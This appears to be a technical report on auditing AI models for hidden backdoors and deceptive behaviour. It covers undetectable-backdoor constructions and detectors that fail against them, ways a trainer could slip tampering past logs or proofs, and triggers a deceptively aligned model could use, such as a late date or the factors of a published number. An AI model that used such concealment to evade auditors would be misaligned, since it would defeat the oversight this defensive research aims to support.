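An auditor with more compute could search for the key directly. In the smallest setting, the key occupies 5 of 64 coordinates, so it has 7.6 million possible positions. For each position, about a million candidate vectors are enough to get close to the right one. Testing a candidate against all 1,200 hidden units takes about 10⁴ operations, so the whole search takes about 10¹⁷. That equals about half a million forward passes of the large model, or less than a ten-millionth of its training compute. The three weight tests together take perhaps 10⁷ operations.

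At the largest setting, with 40 of 128 coordinates, the same search would involve about 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the auditor would need a lattice algorithm instead. Collins and colleagues report no lattice attack at any size. They say they chose the sizes for convenience, without checking them against any hardness threshold, and they warn against treating them as cryptographically meaningful.

### Trigger reconstruction on image classifiers

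*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) applies the sparse PCA idea to trained image classifiers. Its theorem compares the tampered model with a reference model, which is the original with random noise added to some of the final weights. The tampered model differs from the reference only by an extra component along a sparse secret direction.

Three detectors were tested on three network types and three image datasets, with ten tampered and ten reference models for each of the nine combinations. Neural Cleanse looks for a small image change that makes the network assign every image to one class, and flags the network if one class needs an unusually small change. FeatureRE searches for a trigger in the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both the image and the internal features. All three use gradient descent, which takes far less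 compute than an exhaustive search. The average advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN.

Ten models on each side are too few to distinguish a useless detector from a moderately good one. Choudhary and colleagues calculate the advantage as the absolute difference between two alarm rates, so a detector that raised the alarm at random for 30% of all models would still score about 0.16 on average. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine combinations, which could be luck or a real weakness.

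None of the three detectors is an algorithm for sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the theorem covers every efficient detector, including ones designed with full knowledge of the attack. But the theorem is asymptotic, and the tested models are far from meeting its conditions. The theorem requires θ, the extra variance relative to the noise, to be much smaller than k√(log d/m), where m is the number of altered weight vectors. For ResNet-18, a common image network, d is 512 and k is 22. With ten classes, m is 10 and the limit is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues used values of θ between about 9,000 and 26,000 for this network.

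Ordinary principal component analysis needs θ to be only about 7 at this size. The theorem allows the auditor to know the original weights. Subtracting them would leave ten vectors that mostly lie along one line, because the secret component is typically four to seven times as long as the noise meant to hide it. Without the original weights, the auditor would find the pattern harder to detect, since the learned weights would also obscure it.

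An even simpler test, measuring accuracy on ordinary images, would identify most of the tampered ResNet-18 models on the CIFAR-10 dataset. The reference models classify 86.8% of these images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the tampered ones average 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The test would not work for the vision transformer, a more recent type of network, whose accuracy on the same dataset fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

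Choudhary and colleagues defend the size of θ by noting that it doesn't grow faster than k from one network to another. This is compatible with the asymptotic condition but gives no protection at the sizes they tested. They also acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one even in the limit. The auditor's advantage tends to zero but need not become negligible, partly because of attacks like those of Ding and colleagues.

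Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object to the reference model itself, because ordinary training doesn't produce weights with added noise. They conjecture but don't prove that their own backdoor, for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, is undetectable. It amplifies a direction the network has already learned that separates two classes. The altered layer is 512 or 768 units wide, and they merge it into the output layer before delivering the model.

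Eggen and colleagues ran two methods that reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, with default settings on V100 and A100 graphics processors. Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class in at least half of the runs for each of the 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. They report that the attack also withstood SmoothInv, pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding noise to them. They stopped the last three treatments before accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. Fine-tuning lasted five epochs (passes through the training data), although they note that it always succeeds if it goes on long enough, because it then amounts to retraining.

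Eggen and colleagues report no attack based on sparse PCA, and an auditor may not need one. Anyone with sample images of two classes can estimate the secret direction, which isn't random. Ten classes give only 90 ordered pairs, so searching for the right direction is trivial. Eggen and colleagues accept this. They conjecture that even an auditor who knows the direction and the strength of the change can't tell whether someone amplified that direction, because trained networks naturally have strong directions and nobody knows how strong they should be.

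The obstacle here, as in the results of Pichler and colleagues, is the lack of a standard for comparison, which compute can help to supply. An auditor could train many clean models of the same kind and measure how strong these directions usually are. Eggen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the auditor lacks the compute, the expertise or the full training data to train clean models. That assumption doesn't fit an auditor who has the original data and as much compute as the training run used. Eggen and colleagues trained their own models for only five further epochs from publicly available weights, so even a large comparison set would take little compute.

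## What training records add

Training records can provide the kind of standard for comparison that an auditor examining an amplified direction lacks. With some of them, the auditor can also answer questions that no amount of compute could answer from the weights alone. The table ranks the records by what they expose, assuming that each record is genuine and that the auditor also has the records in the rows above it.

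| Record | What it exposes | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Poisoned examples, if the auditor recognises them | Tampered coins, and errors outside the training set |
| Values of the random coins | Crude tampering that fails a test of randomness | Coins that only look random |
| Checkpoints | Updates that don't follow from the data and the coins | Coins that only look random |
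| Origin of the coins | Coins chosen to fit a key | Faults in the declared data or code |
| Everything the trainer computed | The key itself | Triggers that nobody ever computed |

### Data and coins that look honest

The training data helps the auditor if the trainer poisoned it, because the auditor can search the examples or retrain without the suspicious ones. Neither the data nor the random values used in training help against the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the data is clean and no efficient test can detect that the random values were tampered with.

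In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022) imagine a drug company that publishes a clinical study along with a model that fits it perfectly. An auditor with the model and the study data must determine whether the model is right about every patient, or only about those in the study and no better than a coin toss about anyone else. If indistinguishability obfuscation and a certain type of signature scheme exist, no efficient auditor can tell the two cases apart with more than two-thirds accuracy. Almost every valid input outside the training set contains a signature that the auditor has never seen, and the obfuscation hides what the model does with unfamiliar signatures.

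This result holds only if the auditor can't obtain new cases, because an auditor with fresh labelled data could settle the question by measuring the model's accuracy. Moitra and colleagues also prove a version that needs no cryptographic assumptions but gives the trainer more time than the auditor. For any fixed exponent c, a trainer with a larger polynomial budget can fool every auditor limited to about nᶜ steps, at infinitely many sizes n. This version doesn't cover an auditor who has more compute than the trainer.

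### Where the coins came from

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to rule out tampering with the coins. The auditor can supply the coins, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or several servers can produce them jointly. In the third method, each server publishes a sealed commitment to a random number, then all the servers open their commitments and add up the numbers. The total is random as long as at least one server chose its number honestly, because no server could adapt its number to the others.

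The auditor can supply a short seed instead of billions of numbers, if a public generator expands the seed into all the coins that training uses. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. In the earlier Fourier-features example with a thousand hidden units, honest coins fit a given key with probability about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For a 100-coordinate key, a sufficiently fine grid has fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰ candidates. So if the generator's output behaves like random numbers, almost certainly no seed produces a network with a working key. The generator has to be a standard one, because a trainer who designed it could build the key into it.

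The seed can also come from the training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, compute it by hashing all the examples together with a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses, which lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Changing a single bit of the data gives an unrelated seed. They introduced this rule to stop trainers from inventing a false training history, but it also makes it hard to tamper with the coins. A dishonest trainer could still alter the data slightly and repeatedly to look for a convenient seed. Even at one operation per attempt, a trainer who spent the whole training budget of 6 × 10²⁴ operations on this search could fit a chosen key to only about 24 hidden units.

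When the random layer stays frozen, checking the coins takes almost no compute. The auditor regenerates the layer from the seed and compares it with the delivered weights. This comparison also defeats the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which an auditor with unlimited compute can barely detect from the weights alone. When training adjusts every layer, the final weights no longer show the coins, so the auditor needs evidence that training started from the agreed coins and proceeded as declared.

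### Running the training again

The most direct way to check training records is to repeat the training run. Choi and colleagues reject this as a routine method because a government would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. An auditor with enough compute to train one model could repeat that model's run, but the check requires the second run to produce the same weights, which it usually doesn't.

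Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) equals 0, because representable numbers near 10⁸ are eight apart and −10⁸ + 1 is rounded to −10⁸. Different types of graphics processor add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over thousands of training steps.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh describe a way to remove the discrepancies. The trainer calculates in higher precision than the model needs and rounds the intermediate results. Two processors then agree unless a value lies very close to a rounding boundary, so the trainer also shares rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. They replicated training exactly on three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image network with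 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The reference model in this report has 10¹¹ parameters, more than 800 times as many as that language model.

Without exact replication, the auditor has to accept approximate agreement. Suppose that training moved the weights from one checkpoint, W₀, to the next, W₁, and that the auditor's repetition of this segment ends at Ŵ₁. Choi and colleagues use the error measure

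‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

which compares the disagreement with the distance that the weights travelled. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance set by the usual hardware noise. A trainer can hide changes smaller than the tolerance, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the weights could be enough to insert a backdoor. Exact replication would therefore be worth a good deal to an auditor, even at some cost in speed.

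Checkpoints also reduce the compute needed, because the auditor can repeat selected segments of training instead of the whole run. Choi and colleagues choose the segments using the fact that a model briefly overfits to the data it was just trained on. For each example, they subtract the model's error on that example from its average error on held-out data. The difference tends to be largest at the first checkpoint after training on the example. Invented checkpoints, such as those interpolated between two real ones, lack this pattern. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

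The method is much better at detecting false claims about the bulk of the data than at detecting small additions. The auditor can't test for overfitting to examples that the trainer never disclosed. A large addition in one segment produces a suspicious jump in the weights, and an addition spread over many segments will probably show up when the auditor repeats a few of them. A modest addition in a few segments escapes both checks. Choi and colleagues conclude that their method can't yet spot inserted backdoors, which may require only a few poisoned examples. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where training itself produces the data, so nobody can compute a seed from the data beforehand. A seed supplied by the auditor avoids that difficulty.

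### Signed logs

A trainer who must keep a tamper-proof log of every step has fewer opportunities to cheat. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a log that records, for each update, a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the update. Each entry is chained to the one before. Once an entry is complete, a pseudorandom rule determines whether the system must replay that update and compare the results. In tests that replayed 1% of updates, training a model with 2 billion parameters on two processors was at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

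Liu and Sharma also limit the length of the program that performs each update. Without this limit, a trainer could declare all the data truthfully and put the backdoor in the training code.

They report near-certain detection of undeclared data in amounts large enough for effective poisoning, but their experiments spread the tampering evenly over the run. If an auditor replays 1% of updates, the chance that none of k falsified updates is replayed is 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 0.7% for 500. A trainer who put all the tampering into one update would therefore usually escape replay. An auditor with as much compute as the original training run could catch this by repeating every update on the same hardware and comparing each result with the log.

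The log's guarantee covers the updates but not the initial weights or seeds. A trainer could tamper with the seed, then train honestly and produce a valid log, so an auditor would also need a rule about where the seed comes from. The fast version adds what Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption, that the trainer can't extract or alter the code of an obfuscated program that signs the entries.

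### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof avoids such assumptions about software. It shows that someone carried out a specified calculation correctly, without revealing the private inputs. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing protocols for training prove the whole path from the data and a random seed to the final model. The auditor must still check that the seed is acceptable.

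Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it takes far more compute than the training it certifies. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof systems use exact integers modulo a prime, which AI hardware handles poorly, and the prover has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of a 7-billion-parameter model, those values take up about 2.9 terabytes of processor memory in total. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) adds that gradients, the optimiser's state and random sampling make training harder to prove than ordinary use of a model.

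These figures are for a type of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, so a backdoor in the original model would remain and the proof would still be valid. If the same ratio applied to full training, a proof for the 10¹¹-parameter model would take as much processor time as a thousand training runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic, but Liu and Sharma describe it as a formal sketch that needs dedicated hardware.

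Some proofs take less compute because they certify less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies a finished checkpoint's performance on inputs that the auditor chooses, and the compute required doesn't depend on the length of training. Xia and colleagues quote 131 seconds for the main calculations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, but that is the sum of separate benchmarks of the individual operations. A backdoored model would normally pass such a check, because it performs well on ordinary inputs.

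Zero-knowledge proofs are mainly meant to protect secrets, so an auditor who has the complete training record does not need them. Based on the ratio that Xia and colleagues report, such an auditor could repeat the training with about a thousandth of the computation that a proof requires. The proofs are useful when the trainer refuses to hand over the data and weights. Even then, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats them as a fallback. MIRI tentatively prefers a plan in which the trainer commits to the records in advance and a random sample of them is checked on computers with no outside connection.

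Another option is confidential computing, in which the processor protects the calculation and certifies it. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this requires trusting the hardware manufacturer and that current versions are typically unsuitable for training the most powerful models.

All these methods verify that the trainer followed a declared procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is enough only when the client specifies the procedure and buys only compute. A client who also relies on the trainer's expertise has to accept the trainer's choice of data, architecture and code. Verification then shows that any fault lies in something the auditor can read, but the auditor still has to recognise it.

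### The trainer's key in the trainer's log

The most complete record would contain everything the trainer computed, including any work before training officially began. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sees this as a possible answer to its impossibility result for runtime detection. An auditor with the trainer's key could easily recognise the backdoored circuit.

The other constructions have the same weakness. For a Fourier-features network with a thousand hidden units and a key of 100 coordinates, an auditor who has the key can confirm it with only 100,000 multiplications. In the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues, a complete log would show that the trainer chose the secret vector before drawing the matrix, which an auditor without the log could not determine even with unlimited compute.

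This argument has little practical force against a dishonest trainer, who can choose the key on another computer and leave it out of the log. An auditor could require proof that every number in the computation came from an agreed source, but a secret key could not enter a computation that met this requirement, so the auditor would have no key to look for.

The argument is more promising for ordinary training, the case ARC has in mind, where nobody is falsifying anything. Gradient descent does no computation outside the training run, so whatever produced the hidden behaviour is somewhere in that run. But the log contains about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and doesn't identify which of them produced the behaviour.

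### Searching for the explanation alongside the model

In an online exchange with Joe Benton, ARC founder Paul Christiano argued for a way an auditor might use the training process without finding a key in the log. Benton had distinguished two claims about a model that can reach the same output by different mechanisms. The weaker claim is that there is an efficient detector that identifies which mechanism the model used on any given input. The stronger claim is that an efficient algorithm can construct this detector from the model.

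Christiano thinks the stronger claim is false as it stands, because of obfuscated circuits. If someone obfuscates a program that has two mechanisms, a detector exists, since the readable version of the program would serve as one. But no efficient algorithm can recover the readable version from the obfuscated one. He argues that this needn't matter for trained models:

1. Training found the obfuscated circuit by a search with a limited budget.
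2. The readable version is no harder to find than the obfuscated one.
3. A second search of the same kind can therefore find the readable version.
4. The auditor uses the result to check inputs as they arrive.

The auditor would run this second search during training rather than work backwards from a finished model. More generally, Christiano wants the algorithm that constructs the detector to receive extra information as advice, provided the advice is no harder to learn than the model itself, though he says this formulation isn't exactly right.

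If the argument holds, training records reduce the compute the auditor needs from an exponential amount to about that of a second training run. For the model of 10¹¹ parameters, that is within the auditor's compute budget.

Step 2 is plausible for cryptographic obfuscation, where someone writes a readable program and then scrambles it. It is less clear why it should hold for a network that gradient descent built from many small adjustments, because there may never have been a readable version. Step 3 also requires a way to reward the second search for finding the right explanation. Christiano says he is still worried about getting from the weaker claim to this version of the stronger one, particularly because of an example from number theory.

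### 561 and Fermat's test

Fermat's test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n and divides aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers soon fail. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

561 passes the test because of a coincidence among its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For these three primes, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and each of these divides 560. So if a shares no factor with 561, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a on division by 561, as the test requires.

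So the test can pass a number for two different reasons. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this to an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. The predicted pictures may look good because all is well, or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If people use the system to search for plans with good-looking results, they may get plans for tampering, just as a search for primes with some unusual property could find Carmichael numbers instead.

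The test in this example is a few lines long and isn't obfuscated, and an auditor can follow every multiplication. Carmichael numbers are so rare (there are 43 below one million, compared with 78,498 primes) that someone who judged the test on random numbers would see almost no errors. Yet the code doesn't show which of the numbers that pass are prime, and a full record of how someone developed the test wouldn't either.

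A person can factor 561 by hand using brute force, but no compute budget considered here is enough to factor a suitably chosen number of several hundred digits.

The Rabin–Miller test does separate the two cases, because it checks the intermediate steps in computing a^(n−1). For a = 2 and n = 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67 when divided by 561, and 67² leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have a square with remainder 1, so 561 must be composite. The remainder 67 can also be used to factor 561, since 67 − 1 shares the factor 33 with 561 and 67 + 1 shares the factor 17.

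The example doesn't refute the weaker claim, because an efficient detector exists. ARC knows of no clear case where two distinct mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient method can tell them apart. The detector can be difficult to find, though. Mathematicians had Fermat's test for centuries before they found better ones in the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to turn Fermat's test into a better one automatically. The better tests are also somewhat more complex, so a search just powerful enough to find Fermat's test might not find them.

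The parallel-search argument could still work if the better test had a very short description in terms of the old one. ARC imagines an instruction that points to certain parts of Fermat's test and replaces them with random choices. This seems most plausible for a test that replaces the number a with the polynomial a + X and checks whether (a + X)ⁿ agrees with a + Xⁿ, ignoring multiples of n. Nobody has worked out such a description. Christiano guessed that there is a 20% chance that a general theorem about distinguishing mechanisms is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering with sensors.

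How far the example applies to a deceptive model depends on the model's internal structure. If the model has a separate component that checks whether training is over, a mechanistic defence could detect that component. Fermat's test has no such component, because it performs the same multiplications for 561 as for a prime. The example is therefore more worrying for faults that arise from general-purpose reasoning than for faults that depend on a dedicated component.

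### A trigger that nobody ever knew

The key-disclosure argument works because the trainer had to use the key. Ordinary training, however, never has to compute the inputs on which the model will later fail. The weights determine those inputs, just as the definition of Fermat's test determines that 561 will pass, but the inputs need not appear in the data, the coins, the checkpoints or any intermediate result. ARC describes such a system as one that in some sense "doesn't know" whether the sensors are accurate, and so couldn't report it even if it were honest.

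A record can be complete and still contain nothing that helps an auditor find a collision. The honest random layers that Bogdanov and colleagues studied are a mathematical example, because they contain collisions by chance. An auditor who supplied the random coins knows that nobody planted these collisions, but has no list of them and may have no efficient way to find one.

The gap in the record is harmless in that example because nobody would find a collision by accident. For the honest 10-by-100 matrix discussed earlier, a random vector of plus and minus ones has only about a 10⁻²⁸ chance of producing one. But a deceptively aligned model's trigger could be as common as a date later than any in the training data. That trigger would be missing from the record for the same reason, and it would appear in the model's inputs every day.

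## What gradient descent can hide within its own budget

A dishonest trainer can write a hidden behaviour directly into a network with almost no compute. Ordinary training can produce one only through gradient descent, which is limited to 6 × 10²⁴ operations for the 10¹¹-parameter model. If gradient descent can find only fairly simple hidden behaviours within this budget, an auditor with the same budget may be able to find them too.

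*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that networks can express functions that are quick to evaluate but that gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time. The usual example is parity.

### Parity and averaged queries

In the sparse parity problem, each input consists of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner has to find out which k. Finding only some of them doesn't improve its predictions. With k = 3, for example, a learner that knows two of the relevant bits can do no better than guess, because the third bit reverses the label half the time.

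In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, a learner has no access to individual examples. It can only query the average of some bounded quantity over all examples, and the answer may be wrong by up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent works in much the same way, since each component of a gradient is an average over examples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why these averages carry so little information about parity. The answer to a query depends on the hidden set only through the query's correlation with that set's parity. A query's squared correlations with all possible parities sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² sets can have a correlation above τ. For every other set, the answer could be the same as if the labels were random. With τ = 0.01, a query tests at most 10,000 sets. For n = 1,000 and k = 3 there are about 1.7 × 10⁸ sets, so the learner needs at least 17,000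 queries. In general, the number of queries divided by τ² must be at least on the order of nᵏ.

Parity is hard only for learners that can use nothing but averages over examples. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2 in n unknowns. Linear algebra can then find the hidden set from slightly more than 1,000 examples, whatever the value of k.

### Small networks on sparse parity

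*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) tested how close ordinary networks come to this limit. It trained a variety of networks on parities of k bits out of n, with k at most 4 and n at most 30, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of random examples. The networks learned the parities in a number of steps that grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. That is near the statistical-query limit and suggests that SGD does little better than a systematic search through the possible sets of k bits. However, the largest problem has only 27,405 such sets, so the growth rate was measured only on very small cases.

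The networks' error stayed close to chance for most of training, then fell abruptly. The weights had been changing in the right direction throughout, because the average gradient is slightly larger for relevant bits than for irrelevant ones and SGD gradually amplifies the difference. An auditor with checkpoints could probably have identified the relevant bits while the loss curve was still flat.

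Later work has refined the limit of nᵏ queries. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), it corresponds to about nᵏ⁻¹ examples, because each example contributes to the gradients of n weights at once. Kou and colleagues showed in 2024 that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component reaches this limit. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) turns the query limit into a trade-off, in which more distinct units at the start or more precise gradients can make up for less training time. Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025, as mentioned in *Sometimes less is more* (2026), that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units fail to learn particular fixed parities, with a guarantee that strengthens exponentially in k.

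### Standard SGD without the query model

The statistical-query limit doesn't strictly apply to SGD in practice. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that the query model lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, whereas SGD's errors come from randomly sampling examples. As a result, the query model underestimates what SGD can learn in several other learning problems.

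Standard SGD from an ordinary random start has a proven limit on what it can learn. The proof uses the target function sin(⟨u, x⟩), a sine wave along an unknown direction u in d dimensions, which extends parity to continuous inputs. If u has length √d and the learning rate is small enough, a two-layer network makes almost no progress during the first exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if the network's units are sine waves. In that case a single unit with the right weights would compute the target, and a dishonest trainer could set those weights by hand.

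The proof tracks how well the first layer lines up with u. At the start the two are almost unrelated, so the useful part of the gradient is exponentially small. The random part dominates, and the weights move randomly, with no direction more likely than another.

At d = 1,000, the theorem covers only about 22,000 steps, which is a short training run. At about d = 27,000, it covers 10¹³ steps, provided that d is large enough for the theorem to hold (the minimum dimension is unspecified). The theorem also assumes independent, normally distributed inputs.

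Furman and colleagues found the same kind of flatness in tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can express parity. Under a condition on the size of the weights, these networks have no bad local minima, where training could get stuck for good. But learning the parity of n bits leads past saddle points, where the loss is level but not at a minimum. Moving a distance r from one of these points lowers the loss by at most roughly r^(n/2). For 30 bits, a move of length 0.1 lowers the loss by at most about 10⁻¹⁵.

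### A thousand and one queries

An auditor can find the hidden set in a finished model with far less compute than training used. Suppose the model computes the parity of k = 3 hidden bits out of n = 1,000 without error. The auditor picks any input, records the label, and then flips each bit of that input one at a time. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit is one of the three, so 1,001 queries are enough.

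Training needs about n² = 10⁶ examples by the estimate above, if constants and logarithms are ignored. Each example takes as much compute as three forward passes, counting the backward pass. The comparison for other values of k is:

| Relevant bits k | Possible sets | Training, in forward passes | Inspection, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10³ | 1,001 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁶ | 1,001 |
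| 4 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁹ | 1,001 |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 1,001 |

With a budget of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, gradient descent can learn a parity of about eight bits at most. Even a network with a single hidden unit needs 2,000 operations per pass at this input size, so training it to compute an eight-bit parity uses up the whole budget. A trainer who writes the parity in by hand could use 500 bits as easily as three, but the auditor would still find them with 1,001 queries.

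The auditor has an advantage because it can choose the inputs, but training can gain the same advantage if its data happen to be arranged suitably. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2026) studies examples that form a random walk, where each input differs from the previous one by at most one bit. If the label changes, the last flipped bit must be relevant. When three of 1,000 bits are relevant, it takes about 1,800 flips on average to flip all three at least once. The paper proves that a two-layer network can use this information if the training loss compares successive labels. The number of examples needed then grows only about linearly with the number of input bits n, for any fixed number of relevant bits k. Training with large batches and standard losses does not gain this advantage. Learning parity therefore takes so much compute partly because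 the examples are assumed to be independent, but even on a random walk, training takes no less compute than inspection.

### Noise, conditions and hidden variables

The 1,001 queries suffice only if the model makes no errors. If the model is wrong on 10% of inputs, the auditor can repeat the test from several random starting inputs and take a majority vote for each bit. Each comparison uses two inputs, each random on its own, so it goes wrong at most 20% of the time, however the errors are distributed. With 64 starting inputs, the auditor identifies all three bits with 99% probability, using about 64,000 queries, or 2% of the training compute. If the model is right only 60% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, the same calculation gives about 14 million queries, which would take more compute than training did.

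Noise is a greater obstacle for an auditor who has recorded examples but can't query the model. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so linear algebra fails. Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe noisy parity to be hard in general. For a parity of three bits, though, the auditor can test all 1.7 × 10⁸ possible sets of bits against a few hundred examples. This search would fail only for a parity of many bits, which SGD could not have learned from independent examples.

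A parity may also take effect only under some condition, such as when 40 other bits form a particular pattern. About one random input in 10¹² would contain that pattern, so the bit-flipping test would take around 10¹⁵ forward passes, well beyond the 3 × 10¹³ in the auditor's budget. But the pattern would be equally rare in random training data, occurring about nine times in 10¹³ examples, which is far too few to learn a parity from. If the training data contained the pattern more often, an auditor with the training record could start from those examples.

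An auditor will find it harder to allow for a parity of variables that aren't input bits. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) trains a two-layer network on the parity of three hidden variables, each of which affects a whole cluster of input features. The number of examples needed hardly changes as the number of features grows, so training is much easier than on independent bits. Inspection may be harder, because the output of a network that pools the features in each cluster would barely change if only one of them changed. An auditor with the data could find the clusters from correlations between features and change all the features in a cluster together. In a language model, the variables might be whether a request is sincere or whether the date is plausible, and nobody has a complete list of such variables to try.

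### Behaviour that never affects the loss

In all these examples the hidden rule determines the training labels, so learning it lowers the training loss. Learning a behaviour that appears only outside the training data has no such effect. If part of a network does not affect the loss on any training example, its gradient is zero and SGD cannot improve it. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would slowly erase it.

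Gradient descent is unlikely to produce the cryptographic backdoors by accident. A signature check works only if all its parts are right, so a partly built one provides no gradient towards a complete one, and the parts would have to come together by chance. A condition that depends on 128 particular bits would arise with probability about 2⁻¹²⁸ per attempt, and the whole training run performs only about 2⁸² operations.

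The argument also applies to gradual steps towards deception. A model gains from behaving well for strategic reasons only if it already has goals that extend beyond the current training example and knows that it is in training. If it has only one of these, slightly strengthening the other doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent has no obvious path to follow.

However, a zero gradient only prevents training from refining a behaviour separately. The same weights can produce useful answers on training inputs and harmful ones elsewhere, and the useful answers are enough to keep those weights in place. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* similarly argues that several kinds of model, some of them deceptive, can reach zero loss on the same objective, so the loss alone doesn't determine which kind training produces.

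Such a by-product can be much more elaborate than anything gradient descent could have built for its own sake. Suppose a model has learned to plan and to multiply large numbers because both skills lowered the loss. It could decide to misbehave only when a prompt contains the factors of some published number, hundreds of digits long, that nobody has factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but no auditor could produce the trigger, even though no adversary ever held a key.

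This example is hypothetical, and a model with such a policy would have little practical reason to choose a condition that may never occur. But it shows that a trained model can compute functions that SGD cannot learn from examples. The auditor would do better to look inside the network for the place where it compares the product with the published number, and to force that comparison to succeed.

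### A network designed to imitate any learner

A theorem about SGD gives another reason for doubt. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from a polynomial number of examples in polynomial time, then SGD on a suitable network of polynomial size can learn it with almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and the result holds even with some noise in the gradients. SGD can therefore learn parities of any number of bits, because it can imitate the linear algebra that solves them.

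To do this, the network needs starting weights that are far from random. These weights in effect contain the algorithm as a circuit, and the weight updates serve as its memory. Each update must also use a single example, so that the network can record the information that example provides about the hidden set.

With large batches, the information in single examples disappears into the average. Abbe and Sandon measure the resulting difficulty by cross-predictability, which is the expected squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from the class. Two different parities have zero correlation and identical ones have a correlation of 1, so for parities of three bits out of 1,000 the cross-predictability is the chance of drawing the same set twice, about 6 × 10⁻⁹. They prove that the error rate of noisy gradient descent is at least

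½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4),

where C is the cross-predictability, m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise and J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. For m = 1 the second factor is greater than 1 and the bound is useless unless J is very small, which leaves room for the positive result. When both the batch size and 1/C grow faster than any polynomial, the error rate tends to ½, whatever the starting weights.

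The universality theorem matters for auditing because an efficient learner can also hide what it learns, for example by generating a key and storing what it learns in obfuscated form. The fact that SGD produced a network therefore does not, by itself, limit what behaviour could be hidden in it.

An ordinary random start probably doesn't permit this. Barzilai and Shamir describe the network in the universality theorem as "highly synthetic", and they prove that standard SGD fails on a function that other methods learn efficiently. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that, even without noise, training from a random start fails whenever the target correlates too little with randomly initialised networks. They also argue from symmetry that a method that fails on a randomly chosen parity also fails on a typical fixed parity of the same size, because a random start favours no set of bits over any other.

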